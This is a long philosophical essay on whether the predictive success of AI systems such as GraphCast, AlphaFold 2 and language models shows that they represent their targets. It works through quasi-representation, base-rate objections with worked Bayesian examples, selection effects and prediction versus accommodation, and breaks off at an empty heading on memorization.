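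One of the three philosophers later gave a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, raising two doubts about whether the 2024 argument was as plausible as the traditional one and proposing a replacement, which was published in Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's *Explaining AI's Successes* (2026). The new argument's conclusion is only that successful systems contain quasi-representations, which "would count as representations if they embodied aboutness relations". If we replace R in the argument with Q, the claim that A contains an accurate quasi-representation of its target, then the AlphaFold 2 without a history is no longer a counterexample to (b), because it satisfies Q just as the real one does.

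The new conclusion is weaker and therefore easier to support. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say that it is also compatible with selective realism, the view that we should believe only certain parts of successful theories, and even with anti-realism, because "quasi-representation" can be read in a thin sense. Their main claim is again comparative, namely that the revised argument has whatever force no-miracles reasoning has in the traditional case.

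### GraphCast and what it quasi-represents

Their example is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather forecasting system. According to *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, it uses a grid of more than a million points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. At each point it predicts five variables at the surface, including temperature and wind, and six in the atmosphere. It then feeds its predictions back in to forecast the next step, much as a language model extends a text. It learned from 39 years of weather data and outperformed the leading physics-based forecast on over 90 percent of 1,380 measures, according to *Understanding machine learning weather prediction by designing a cost-efficient model*.

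A physics-based forecasting model contains quantities that stand for pressure and wind, and equations for how they change. The quasi-representational explanation of GraphCast's success is that its activations contain structures that play a similar role, whether or not those structures are about the atmosphere. This explanation would not be very informative if GraphCast merely retrieved what had followed similar weather in the same place.

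*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* reports that GraphCast predicted the location, timing and amount of Dubai's record 2024 rainfall remarkably well eight days ahead, although rain this heavy was far outside the training data for the region. To find out how, the researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which they capped the rainfall in dynamically similar events elsewhere but left the records around Dubai unchanged. The forecast for Dubai became substantially worse. GraphCast had evidently applied what it learned from storms in other regions to Dubai, so a memory of Dubai's weather cannot explain its success.

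This supports the view that GraphCast has learned something general about how such storms develop. However, the same researchers found that it can extrapolate from weaker events to stronger ones only to a limited extent. Laws of atmospheric physics would apply at any strength, so GraphCast may instead have learned something more like a catalogue of storm types that can occur anywhere. Either the laws or the catalogue would be a quasi-representation of the weather, and the no-miracles argument does not establish which one GraphCast has.

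Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their notion against the worry that it is underspecified. An internal structure that isn't about anything might match many things equally well, whereas a state's being about something settles, at least in principle, what it has to match to be accurate. The natural remedy is to let the task determine the target, so that we assess AlphaFold 2's structures against proteins and GraphCast's against the atmosphere.

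An AI system's task does not always determine precisely enough what the system is a model of. In 2024, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel pointed out that the simple pendulum is an inaccurate model of the pendulum in a longcase clock but an accurate model of how length and gravity affect the period. They also noted that it is not always obvious what an AI system has learned to represent. In an example from medicine, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect cancer in tissue slides from one hospital, and argue that it captured features of that hospital's staining procedure as well as features of the cancer. Further success on slides from the same hospital can't show which features it relies on. Testing it on slides from a hospital with a different procedure helps, because only the features of the cancer stay the same.

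Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel also defend their argument against the charge that it is trivial. Every successful system has some internal structure that produces correct outputs from its inputs. If any such structure counts as an accurate quasi-representation, then saying that a system succeeds because it quasi-represents its target means little more than saying that it succeeds because it gives the right outputs. In *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, Kieval similarly worries that a concept of representation loose enough to include generic networks may be trivial.

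Compression can give the claim some content. Pizzochero and Ratti take quasi-representations to be close to what Daniel Dennett calls real patterns. Dennett considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form five evenly spaced bars, a much shorter description is enough. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. On this reading, a network with far fewer parameters than its task has possible inputs might qualify, but Ned Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible input, would not, since it compresses nothing.

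The revised argument is nontrivial, but its conclusion is weak, particularly for language. The tendency of "New" to come before "York" is also a real pattern, and a model that used only such regularities would contain quasi-representations of them. So we cannot use the argument to distinguish a model that tracks the world from one that uses only surface statistics unless we specify which patterns the model has to capture.

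### A version from mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the causal mechanisms inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that this is a sensible project because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The paper supports this claim with its own no-miracles argument about generalization, which it defines as using regularities in the training data to solve a task on unseen data. The argument is that if a network generalizes, the best explanation is that it has picked up structure that really is in the training data, and thus in the natural world.

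Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce a record of an idealized pendulum's position at every moment. The world contains such regularities, training data sampled from the world contain them too, and a network generalizes to the extent that it learns them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks may have memorized some answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", so they do not infer interesting structure from every success.

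One set of criteria for representation is stricter than Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's criteria for quasi-representation. Activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and misrepresentation must be possible. To test the last requirement, researchers insert the information into the activations for an input that lacks the property. This should predictably make the network more likely to treat the input as if it had the property. Because researchers can test each requirement directly, predictive success only has to give them a reason to run the tests.

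Predictive success would be a poor guide to exactly what structure a network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the activations at each layer. Two networks can produce all the same outputs but compute them differently, so predictive success can at most show that there is some structure to discover. It also doesn't guarantee that people could understand this structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat that as a separate conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

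The inference from the training data to the natural world is fairly safe for AlphaFold 2, whose training data are mostly measured protein structures. A language model's training data are text, which is also part of the natural world, so a model that had learned only which words follow which would also have learned "structure in the world". But people who say that a language model represents the world usually mean that it represents what the text describes, such as cats and cities.

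### The extra premise for language models

For AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, the thing the system should represent is also the thing that scientists check its predictions against. They compare AlphaFold 2's predictions with proteins and GraphCast's with the weather. A base language model's training target is text, and its loss on held-out text measures how well it matches text. If we apply the no-miracles argument to this success, we get the conclusion that the model accurately quasi-represents regularities of text. Call this claim T, and let W be the claim that it accurately quasi-represents the things the text describes. To get from T to W, we need an extra premise:

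(d) P(W | T and S) is high.

In words, a model that captures the regularities of text well enough to be this successful probably does so, at least in part, by capturing what the text is about. The probabilities combine as

P(W | S) ≥ P(W | T and S) × P(T | S).

If both probabilities on the right are 0.9, the probability of W is at least 0.81. If P(W | T and S) is only 0.3 and the other probability stays at 0.9, this lower bound falls to 0.27, however well the model predicts text.

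Protein language models show that something like (d) can be true. ESM-2, a model from Meta with 650 million parameters, treats a protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. As Pizzochero and Ratti describe, it was trained to fill in hidden letters in tens of millions of sequences. Nothing in this task refers to shapes, but its developers, Lin and colleagues, predicted proteins' three-dimensional structures from its activations. They had to train another network on known structures to do this, so their result shows that information about structure can be decoded from the activations, not that ESM-2 uses it to fill in letters.

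If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes as well. The protein's shape therefore affects which letters occur together, so a model that tracks the shape can predict hidden letters better.

Cats and cities also leave traces in text, but through people, who misremember, lie, write fiction and repeat each other. A text can be wrong about where a city is, whereas an amino acid sequence cannot be wrong about the protein's shape. When the text is wrong, a model of the writer's beliefs predicts it better than a model of the city. Premise (d) is more plausible where writers are mostly well informed and the facts affect the text in ways that are hard to predict by other means. It is clearly false for weak kinds of success. A table of how often each word follows another predicts text much better than chance and satisfies T in the thin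 sense, but no one would say that it tracks where the cat is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably grant (d), since they go directly from the training data to the world. So would supporters of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, observed that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models grow, even between models of text and models of images, and suggested that these representations are converging on a shared model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the evidence fits a weaker explanation equally well, on which large training sets lead different models to similar structures because these are useful, whether or not they match reality. The objection seems right about what convergence alone can show. But while shared training data might explain agreement between models of text,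 it is a less plausible explanation of agreement between models of text and models of images, because what a caption and a photograph have in common is mostly the scene.

An externalist theory of content would not be enough to avoid (d). *Making AI Intelligible* contends that the content of an AI system's states depends on its environment and on society, rather than on the details of its computations. If so, a language model's states may be about cats and cities even though its training target was text. This would provide the aboutness that quasi-representations lack, but (d) also requires accuracy, which aboutness does not guarantee.

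Bender and Koller would reject (d), because they think that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot connect words to things. *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives another reason to doubt (d), which is that training keeps the statistical structure of text but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check a model's claims, but it is less of a problem for (d), because a representation can be accurate without including the evidence behind it, just as an atlas can be accurate without including the surveyors' notebooks.

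Scientific realists can consistently accept or deny that success at predicting text supports W, because the standard no-miracles argument contains nothing like (d). They can accept that argument for physics and extend it to AlphaFold 2 without applying it to text prediction. The claim that the two arguments succeed or fail together applies to systems whose success scientists measure against the target itself, which excludes base language models.

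A constructive empiricist, who believes only what theories imply about observable things, might accept (d) for cats but reject it for electrons. A model could capture the regularities in physicists' texts about electrons by representing the physicists' theory, whether or not that theory is true.

The two cases are more alike when the language model is fine-tuned. If developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, they measure its success against what a computer does when it runs the code, not against what somebody wrote. The argument for such a model does not need to rely on T, but it needs its own version of (b), namely that the model would be unlikely to succeed unless it accurately quasi-represented how the code behaves. Correct answers to factual questions are a less clear case, because people have usually written the answers down already, so a model can succeed by matching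 text, as a base model does. AlphaFold 2 could not have succeeded this way at CASP14, because the organizers chose proteins whose structures were not yet public.

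## Base rates: how much accuracy alone can support

Suppose that most models that represent their target succeed, and that most models that don't represent it fail. We still can't conclude from a particular model's success that it probably represents its target, because that also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the relevant models, successful or not, that represent their target.

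### Rare conditions and false positives

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it always detects the disease but is also positive for 5 percent of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive then has only about a 2 percent chance of having the disease. Out of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, but about 50 of the 999 healthy people do too, so only about one positive result in 51 is correct. *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Devitt 2019) reports that most of the staff and students at Harvard Medical School who faced a question like this answered 95 percent. Ignoring how rare the disease is in this way is known as the base-rate fallacy.

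The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument makes the same mistake. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, repeats the charge and concludes that there is no realistic hope of reviving the argument. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, agree. They compare theories to patients and success to a positive test result. If only one theory in 1,000 is approximately true, most successful theories may be false even though false theories rarely succeed. A stricter test may not help enough. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, supposes that every true theory succeeds and only 1 percent of false ones do. With one true theory in 1,000, a successful theory still has only about a 9 percent chance of being true.

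The same reasoning applies to AI systems. As before, let S mean that a model is successful and R that it accurately represents its target. Bayes's theorem gives

P(R | S) = P(S | R) P(R) / [ P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | not-R) P(not-R) ].

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before we take the model's success into account, and P(R | S) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The premises that P(S | R) is high and P(S | not-R) is low don't determine the prior. If these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.9, but a prior of 0.01 gives only 0.08.

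Success is still evidence. It raises the probability of R whenever P(S | R) is greater than P(S | not-R), just as the positive test raised the probability of disease about twentyfold. But realists want to conclude that a successful theory is probably true, not merely that it is more probable than before. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, works out what this takes for the claim that a theory is empirically adequate, and the algebra is the same for R. If every model that represents its target succeeds, the posterior exceeds one half only when

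P(S | not-R) < P(R) / (1 − P(R)).

Even if every model that represents the world predicts successfully, some models without a representation may succeed too. If the prior probability that a model has a representation is 0.05, success makes a representation more likely than not only if less than about 5 percent of the models without one succeed. If a quarter of them succeed, the prior has to be above 0.2.

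Realists could add the premise that the prior is high enough. But Magnus and Callender think that if realists have independent grounds for a high prior, they hardly need the no-miracles argument, and if they don't, they are assuming what their opponents deny. An unknown base rate is also a problem for the argument against realism from past theories that were successful but false. Most successful theories of the past may have been false because success is a poor sign of truth, or because true theories were rare at the time. A list of networks that succeed without representing anything interesting likewise does not show that success is poor evidence of representation, unless we also know how many networks without such representations fail.

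Repeated success can make up for a low prior if the successes are independent of one another. *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (Boge, 2018) discusses a proposal by Cornelis Menke to treat theories with two or more successful predictions differently from theories with only one. Suppose each success is nine times as likely for a model that represents its target as for one that doesn't, and the successes are independent. Starting from a prior of 0.001, the probability that the model represents its target rises to 0.009 after one success, 0.075 after two, 0.42 after three and 0.87 after four. A language model's correct answers are not independent, so thousands of them don't justify the near certainty that this calculation would give. If a model can get one question right by choosing the country that texts mention most often with a city, it can get many similar questions right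 in the same way, and a thousand such answers may be little more evidence than one.

### Estimating the prior from the success rate

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have proposed constraining the prior by starting from the frequency of success in a whole field of research rather than from one successful theory. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström 2025) reconstructs and defends their proposal. Dawid and Hartmann's use of this frequency is why Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel included the observed frequency F in their argument about AI systems.

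A successful model either represents its target or doesn't, so

P(S) = P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | not-R) (1 − P(R)).

Subtracting P(S | not-R) from both sides gives

P(S) − P(S | not-R) = P(R) [ P(S | R) − P(S | not-R) ],

and therefore

P(R) = [ P(S) − P(S | not-R) ] / [ P(S | R) − P(S | not-R) ].

If models without a representation succeed only 10 percent of the time, and models in general succeed more often than that, models with a representation must be raising the average. Given the prior probability P(R) that a model has a representation, the posterior probability after it succeeds (S) is P(S | R) P(R) / P(S).

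No one has measured these probabilities for AI systems, so the numbers here only illustrate the formula. Suppose that P(S | R) = 0.9, P(S | not-R) = 0.1 and P(S) = 0.3. Then the prior P(R) is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the posterior P(R | S) is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. In a population of 1,000 models, 250 represent their target, and 225 of these succeed. Of the other 750, 75 succeed. So 225 of the 300 successful models represent their target, compared with 250 of all 1,000 models.

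As this case shows, the argument can work even when success is uncommon. Dyck cites Dawid and Hartmann's result that the posterior is above one half whenever P(S) is more than twice P(S | not-R).

Now suppose that models without a representation succeed 25 percent of the time instead of 10, and leave the other two numbers alone. The prior falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, and the posterior falls to about 0.23. There are still 300 successful models in 1,000, but only about 69 of them represent their target. The result is very sensitive to this one number:

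| P(S given not-R) | Prior P(R) | Posterior P(R given S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

*P(S | R) is 0.9 and P(S) is 0.3 throughout.*

In the last row, models without a representation succeed as often as models in general, so there is no extra success for representation to explain.

In the third case, P(S | not-R) is again 0.1, but we count only models that their developers have released, and we suppose that 85 percent of these succeed. The prior rises to 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94, and the posterior to about 0.99. We seem to have become almost certain that a successful model represents its target, although we have learned nothing about the inside of any model.

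The error was to keep 0.1 as the value of P(S | not-R). Developers tend to release models that do well, so most released models that lack a representation succeeded anyway. Suppose that, of the 1,000 models in the first case, developers release all 300 successes and a random 53 of the 700 failures. The success rate among released models is then 85 percent. But about 126 of the released models do not represent their target, and 75 of those succeed, so P(S | not-R) among released models is about 0.6. P(S | R) also rises, to 0.99. With these values, the formula still gives a posterior of 0.75, because the successful models are the same 300 as before.

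Magnus and Callender make this point about scientific theories. A realist could count only the theories that mature sciences accept, nearly all of which are successful, but scientists accepted them partly because they were successful. The realist would then avoid neglecting the base rate, but would be using a biased sample. Dyck adds that P(S | not-R) means something different in a restricted population, and is probably higher there, because scientists have already discarded the clearly inferior theories.

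### Does the fallacy charge depend on random sampling?

It can also be right to restrict the population. Henderson (2017) argues in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* that the charge of fallacy assumes that the theory is a random draw from the whole population of theories. In an example that Devitt quotes from an earlier version of Henderson's paper, a doctor sends a patient for testing because he or she has symptoms of the disease. The share of sick people in the general population is then the wrong prior. If one in five patients with these symptoms has the disease, a patient who tests positive on our imaginary test has an 83 percent chance of having it. Scientists do not choose theories at random either, and training does not pick a language model's parameters at random.

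However, a doctor can find out how many patients with these symptoms have the disease. We would need a similar figure for the theories that scientists choose to test, or for the networks that developers train. Henderson distinguishes a "local" no-miracles argument about one theory from a "global" one about science as a whole, and uses the global argument to support the local one. As Nyström explains, the high success rate of science is supposed to be evidence that scientists' methods favour approximately true theories. Boge and Dyck have both objected that favouring true theories sets no minimum for the prior. Methods that raise the share of true theories from one in a million to one in a thousand strongly favour true theories, but a successful theory could still easily be false.

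Devitt also thinks the critics have chosen the wrong population, but for a different reason. Realists believe in well-established theories, which scientists have tested thoroughly and accepted. All of these theories are successful, whether or not they are true, because an unsuccessful theory would not have become well established. The false-positive rate in this population is therefore 100 percent. The base rate is the share of well-established theories that are true. Devitt writes that "the base-rate is the thesis," because realists are making a claim about that share, so they can hardly be neglecting it.

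This means realists do not commit the fallacy, but it does not support their thesis. Devitt, who used to defend the no-miracles argument, now considers it dubious. For AI, the equivalent would be considering only models that have done well in extensive testing. If all of these succeed, P(S), P(S | R) and P(S | not-R) are all 1, and the formula for the prior becomes 0/0. We then cannot use success to work out which of the models represent their targets, or how many do.

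*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) offers a simpler defence, that people commit the fallacy only if they have access to the relevant base rate, which we don't have for scientific theories. That may be right about the word "fallacy", but a doctor who doesn't know how common a disease is still can't tell a patient that a positive result means she probably has it.

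### Can success rates carry over to a new case?

Dawid and Hartmann's repair requires an estimate of P(S) for a new theory, which they take from the success rate of earlier theories in the same field. Boge's first objection, as Nyström describes it, is that theories may have little in common apart from their subject. For example, a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece might be moderately successful. If a stranger arrives and makes a forecast, Boge thinks our expectation of success should depend on whether the stranger shares the group's methods and beliefs.

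Nyström replies that if we know only that the newcomer belongs to the group, we have to treat the newcomer as a random member. Suppose we think it equally likely that 20 percent or 60 percent of forecasters in the group are successful. The newcomer's chance of success is then the average, 40 percent. If we learn that one other forecaster has succeeded, the probability of the 60 percent hypothesis rises to 0.75, and the newcomer's chance rises to 50 percent. A critic who thinks the newcomer differs from the others in some relevant way has to say how.

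This is a reasonable reply on behalf of a theory we know nothing about, but we usually know something about a language model's size, its training text and whether developers have fine-tuned it. Any of these might make earlier models a poor guide to it.

Boge's second objection is that if the theories in a field fall into c groups, and theories from different groups cannot both be approximately true, the prior can be at most 1/c. One of Boge's examples is nuclear physics, where physicists make successful predictions with models that disagree about whether certain interactions are strong or negligible. With five such groups, the prior can be no higher than 0.2, so something in the first numerical case, which gave 0.25, has to change.

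Nyström responds by giving up the low value of P(S | not-R) and keeping the estimate of P(S). If several incompatible theories succeed, then false theories evidently succeed fairly often. In the numerical case, a prior of 0.2 requires P(S | not-R) to be 0.15, which gives a posterior of 0.6 instead of 0.75. This response preserves the validity of Dawid and Hartmann's argument, which is Nyström's only aim, but not its premises.

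This objection seems weaker for networks than for theories. Two networks can both represent the locations of cities accurately even if they arrange the information differently, much as two maps with different projections can both be accurate. Networks would be incompatible in Boge's sense only if they represented the same cities as being in different places.

Sprenger proposes using evidence besides a theory's success. In Sprenger's model, a theory with j satisfactory alternatives, including ones nobody has thought of, has a probability of 1/(j + 1) of being the empirically adequate one. A theory with many good alternatives is also less likely to survive for decades without major change, so long stability is evidence that there are few alternatives, and therefore that the theory is empirically adequate. Under these assumptions, a probability of just over 0.1 that there are no alternatives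 is enough to give a stable, successful theory a posterior above one half, even if P(S | not-R) is very high.

Sprenger concludes that it is misleading to ask whether "the" no-miracles argument is any good, because it can be strong in a stable discipline with few alternatives and weak in another. An equivalent of this stability is hard to find for language models. Developers replace their models often, but usually because a new one performs better, which does not show that the old one lacked accurate representations. If a kind of model stays in use for a long time, this may only show that it is profitable.

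### What population does a language model belong to?

To use the success rate, we have to choose which population of models to count. One model belongs to many populations with different base rates, and there may be no fact about which is right. This is the reference-class problem. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel chose predictive AI systems that scientists use, which is a reasonable population for AlphaFold 2 but not for a chatbot.

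One candidate reference class is the set of all possible parameter settings for a given architecture. Almost all of these settings predict text no better than chance, so P(S) and P(S | not-R) are both practically zero. The posterior then depends on the ratio between these two tiny probabilities, which nobody knows.

Training runs are a more natural choice because they produce the models. But developers do not publish all their failures, and the success rate depends on how strictly we define success. If success only means predicting held-out text much better than chance, nearly every completed run succeeds. Then either nearly every trained model represents what the text describes, or a model can easily succeed without representing it, and we cannot tell which from the success rate.

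Released models are easier to count, but selection has already distorted their success rate, as in the third numerical case. They are also far from independent, because developers often fine-tune many models from the same base model, and they train different base models on much of the same text. A hundred successful models may therefore amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence. Dawid and Hartmann expect disagreements about the prior to fade as evidence from new theories accumulates, but this takes much longer if most of the new cases are near copies of old ones.

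Finally, we could count tasks for a single model. This fits the claim we want to test better than the other options do, because a model may represent the locations of cities but not the location of the cat in a story. However, there is no neutral way to count tasks. Naming the country of a given city could be one task or thousands. Magnus and Callender raise the same problem for theories, asking how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. The choice of tasks also affects P(S | not-R), because some tasks are much easier than others to do without representing the world.

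Magnus and Callender recommend giving up "wholesale" arguments about all successful theories in favour of "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos. For language models, this would mean asking whether a particular model represents a particular domain, rather than whether successful models in general represent the world. A retail argument may still need base rates, but researchers can often find them independently. When physicists looked for the W particle, for example, they had to know how often other processes produce similar events, which they could calculate from theories they had already tested.

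### The disputed quantity

Once people agree on a population and a standard of success, they can find P(S) by counting. P(S | R) is not usually controversial either, though a model could have a good representation and use it badly. These two numbers and P(S | not-R) determine the prior. So people who accept the same success rate can still disagree about what it shows if they disagree about P(S | not-R). In the first two numerical cases, one person thinks that models without a representation succeed 10 percent of the time and another thinks 25 percent. That difference alone could lead the first to conclude that a successful model probably represents its target and the second to conclude that it probably doesn't.

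More test results of the same kind will not settle this. If a model passes another hundred tests, one person will attribute the successes to representation, and the other will reply that they are possible without it. Harder and less familiar tests can help, but knowing that a test is hard to pass without a representation already means knowing something about P(S | not-R).

Researchers can estimate part of this quantity by measuring how often systems known to lack the representation, such as a table of word frequencies or a system built on static word embeddings, succeed at the same task. This is like measuring the background events in the search for the W particle. If such systems often succeed, the task provides little evidence of representation. If they fail, the result is less informative, because not-R covers every way of succeeding without a representation, including ways that only a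 large network could use and that nobody has thought of. For a base language model, it includes capturing the regularities of text in great detail without tracking what the text is about.

To find out how often trained networks succeed in these ways, researchers would have to examine the mechanisms of a sample of networks, determine which ones represent the target, and count how many of the others succeed. The sample must include failures. If it contains only famous successful models, every network without a representation will be a success, and P(S | not-R) will seem to be 1. Alternatively, researchers could take a random sample of successful networks and count how many represent the target, which would estimate the posterior directly.

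Magnus and Callender would say that the no-miracles argument is then superfluous, and for the networks in the sample it is. But if 15 of 20 randomly chosen successful networks turned out to represent their target, we would have reason to expect that an unexamined successful network from the same population does too. The no-miracles argument would become an ordinary statistical inference with an observed base rate.

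Magnus and Callender also note that a cheap, unreliable test is useful for deciding who should have an expensive, reliable one. In the medical example, only about 51 people out of 1,000 would need the second test. Researchers could likewise use high scores on unfamiliar tasks to decide which language models to examine with a more reliable test.

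## Selection effects and the difference between old and novel successes

Most language models that people have heard of predict well. Training changes a network that predicts badly, developers shelve versions that disappoint them, and the press rarely reports mediocre test scores. If this filtering explains why the models we know are successful, we may not need accurate representation to explain their success. Philosophers of science have argued about the same objection to the no-miracles argument since 1980.

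### Van Fraassen's Darwinian explanation

Bas van Fraassen, the founder of constructive empiricism, introduced the objection with the example of a mouse that runs from a cat. Augustine had explained that the mouse runs because it perceives the cat as its enemy, so its mind correctly reflects a fact about the world. Van Fraassen's Darwinist explains the behavior without referring to the mouse's mind. Species that could not cope with their enemies died out, so we see only those that can. Van Fraassen applied the same reasoning to science. Park's *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism* quotes him as saying that theories face fierce competition and "[o]nly the successful theories survive". This would explain why current theories predict well without appealing to their truth.

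Language models go through selection at three levels. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training, favours settings with a low loss. Developers train several versions, compare them on test questions and release the best. Benchmarks and publicity then determine which successes the public hears about, since a developer that tries thirty tests can advertise the ten best results. On a Darwinian view, this history fully explains why the famous models do well.

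Jarrett Leplin replied in 1997 with an example from tennis. Wimbledon's strict selection explains why the final contains great players, but not what makes these two players great, which is presumably their speed, technique and composure. Their ability explains how they survived the selection. An equally good player who boycotts the tournament has been through no selection, but their ability has the same sort of explanation.

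Park distinguishes two questions that the phrase "the success of science" conflates: why we have successful theories, and why a particular theory is successful. Van Fraassen's explanation reverses cause and effect if it is meant to answer the second question, because a theory's success causes its survival. A defender could say that van Fraassen only meant to answer the first. Park replies that realism still explains something that selection does not.

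Leplin's reply applies almost unchanged to developers' choice of which model to release. Choosing a model does not alter its parameters, so whatever makes it answer well was there before the choice.

Gradient descent is a harder case because it changes a single network step by step instead of selecting a finished network from many. Training therefore helps explain why the network succeeds, much as coaching helps explain why a tennis player wins. But coaching helps her win by improving skills such as her serve, and training helps the network succeed by changing its parameters. We can still ask what those parameters do. A copy of AlphaFold 2 with the same parameters but no training history would predict protein structures just as well.

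If successes get more publicity than failures, some of the reported successes may be luck, which needs no deeper explanation. For example, the Wimbledon singles draw has 128 players, and each finalist has won six matches in a row. If a coin toss decided every match, two players would still reach the final with six straight wins. We are convinced that tennis takes skill because the same players keep winning at other tournaments, not because of a finalist's record in one.

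Leplin's reply also establishes less than a realist needs. It shows that something makes each successful model successful, but not that the same thing does so in every case or that this thing is accurate representation. Peter Lipton compared selection to a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but to explain why a particular member does, we have to look at that person's genes. About a fifth of red-haired people lack the genotype usually associated with red hair, so red hair does not have the same underlying cause in everyone. Similarly, one language model might answer questions about capitals using something like a map and another using word frequencies, and both could pass the same test.

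Selection and representation are also compatible. A mouse may run because it recognizes cats, and mice may be able to recognize cats because cats ate the ones that couldn't. According to teleosemantic theories, selection even gives internal states their content. Van Fraassen's explanation competes with representation only if selection would have produced the same success without representation.

### What selection alone predicts

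If coin tosses decided Wimbledon, selection would completely explain the finalists' records, and each finalist would have the same one in 64 chance as any other player of reaching the final next year. We can therefore test whether there is more to a success than selection by looking at cases that played no part in the selection.

Suppose 300 forecasting programs guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions. Each has about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right, so about six probably will, and a report on only those six would make guessing look like skill. On 20 new questions, the same six would probably average about ten right.

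Luck becomes a worse explanation as the selecting test gets longer. If N programs guess on n yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is no more than

N × (1/2)ⁿ.

If 1,000 programs guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is less than one in 1,000. A program with a perfect score is therefore probably better than a guesser, and we can expect it to do well on further questions of the same kind, even though we selected it for its past success. But this calculation assumes that the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, and it implies nothing about questions from anywhere else. It also doesn't help us assess models trained by gradient descent, which in effect searches far more parameter settings than anyone could test. Such a model can achieve a low loss on the training text through memorization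 alone.

Suppose developers select a model by asking it where the cat is in a set of stories, and in every story the cat is on the last piece of furniture mentioned. A model that tracks the cat and a model that repeats the last piece of furniture will both get perfect scores. In a new story, the cat jumps onto the sofa and then somebody polishes the table. The model that tracks the cat answers "sofa", while the other answers "table". Both models passed the same selection, so selection cannot explain why only one of them is right, and the explanation has to come from what each model computes.

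Defenders of van Fraassen have argued that selection does give us a reason to expect further success. We are not surprised when a species that has survived until now goes on surviving, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. But this exception takes away most of the argument's force. Environments do change over long periods, and about 99 percent of all species that ever existed are extinct. Succeeding on an unfamiliar kind of case is like surviving in a new environment, where past survival gives us the least reason to expect further survival.

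### Prediction and accommodation

Scientists often know some of the evidence before they construct a theory, and make sure the theory fits it. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. Realists who restrict the no-miracles argument to novel predictions rely on something like this view.

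Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, distinguishes three main accounts of what makes evidence novel. On the temporal account, evidence is novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. On the heuristic account, it is novel if the theory was not built to fit it. On the theoretical account, which goes back to Musgrave, it is novel if no other theory explains it. Neptune's position was novel in the temporal sense in 1846. Mercury's irregular orbit was not, because astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein explained it. Many philosophers still count it as a novel success for general relativity because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce it.

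The heuristic account suits language models best, provided we add that the evidence must not have helped anyone choose the model either. On this account, a question about a ship's cargo in 1820 may be novel if the only record is a logbook that nobody has scanned. Questions about the future are convenient because their answers could not have been in the training data. The no-miracles argument also depends on an idea from the theoretical account. A correct answer is weak evidence of representation if a table of word frequencies would have produced it too, however new the question is.

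In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober argue that it matters whether a theory was built to fit the evidence because such a theory may overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents of the data along with the pattern. For example, a polynomial curve of degree nine or less can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions, but it fits their measurement errors too and will usually miss an eleventh point badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that building a theory to fit the evidence, which they call accommodation, is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

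Developers test language models on held-out text, and a low loss there is good evidence that a model has not merely fitted the peculiarities of its training text. But the held-out text comes from the same websites and books, so it gives much less protection against rules that work only for that kind of text. If writers usually mention the cat's location last, a rule that picks the last piece of furniture mentioned will do well on both training and held-out text.

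Predictivism is also controversial. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) argues that accommodating old evidence has an advantage too. Dellsén uses the neutral word "correct" for whatever the evidence supports, so that anti-realists can take it to mean empirically adequate or instrumentally reliable. The same caution seems right for AI, because novel successes may be better evidence than old ones that a model is reliable, without being evidence that it is reliable because it represents the world.

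### Memorization and contaminated benchmarks

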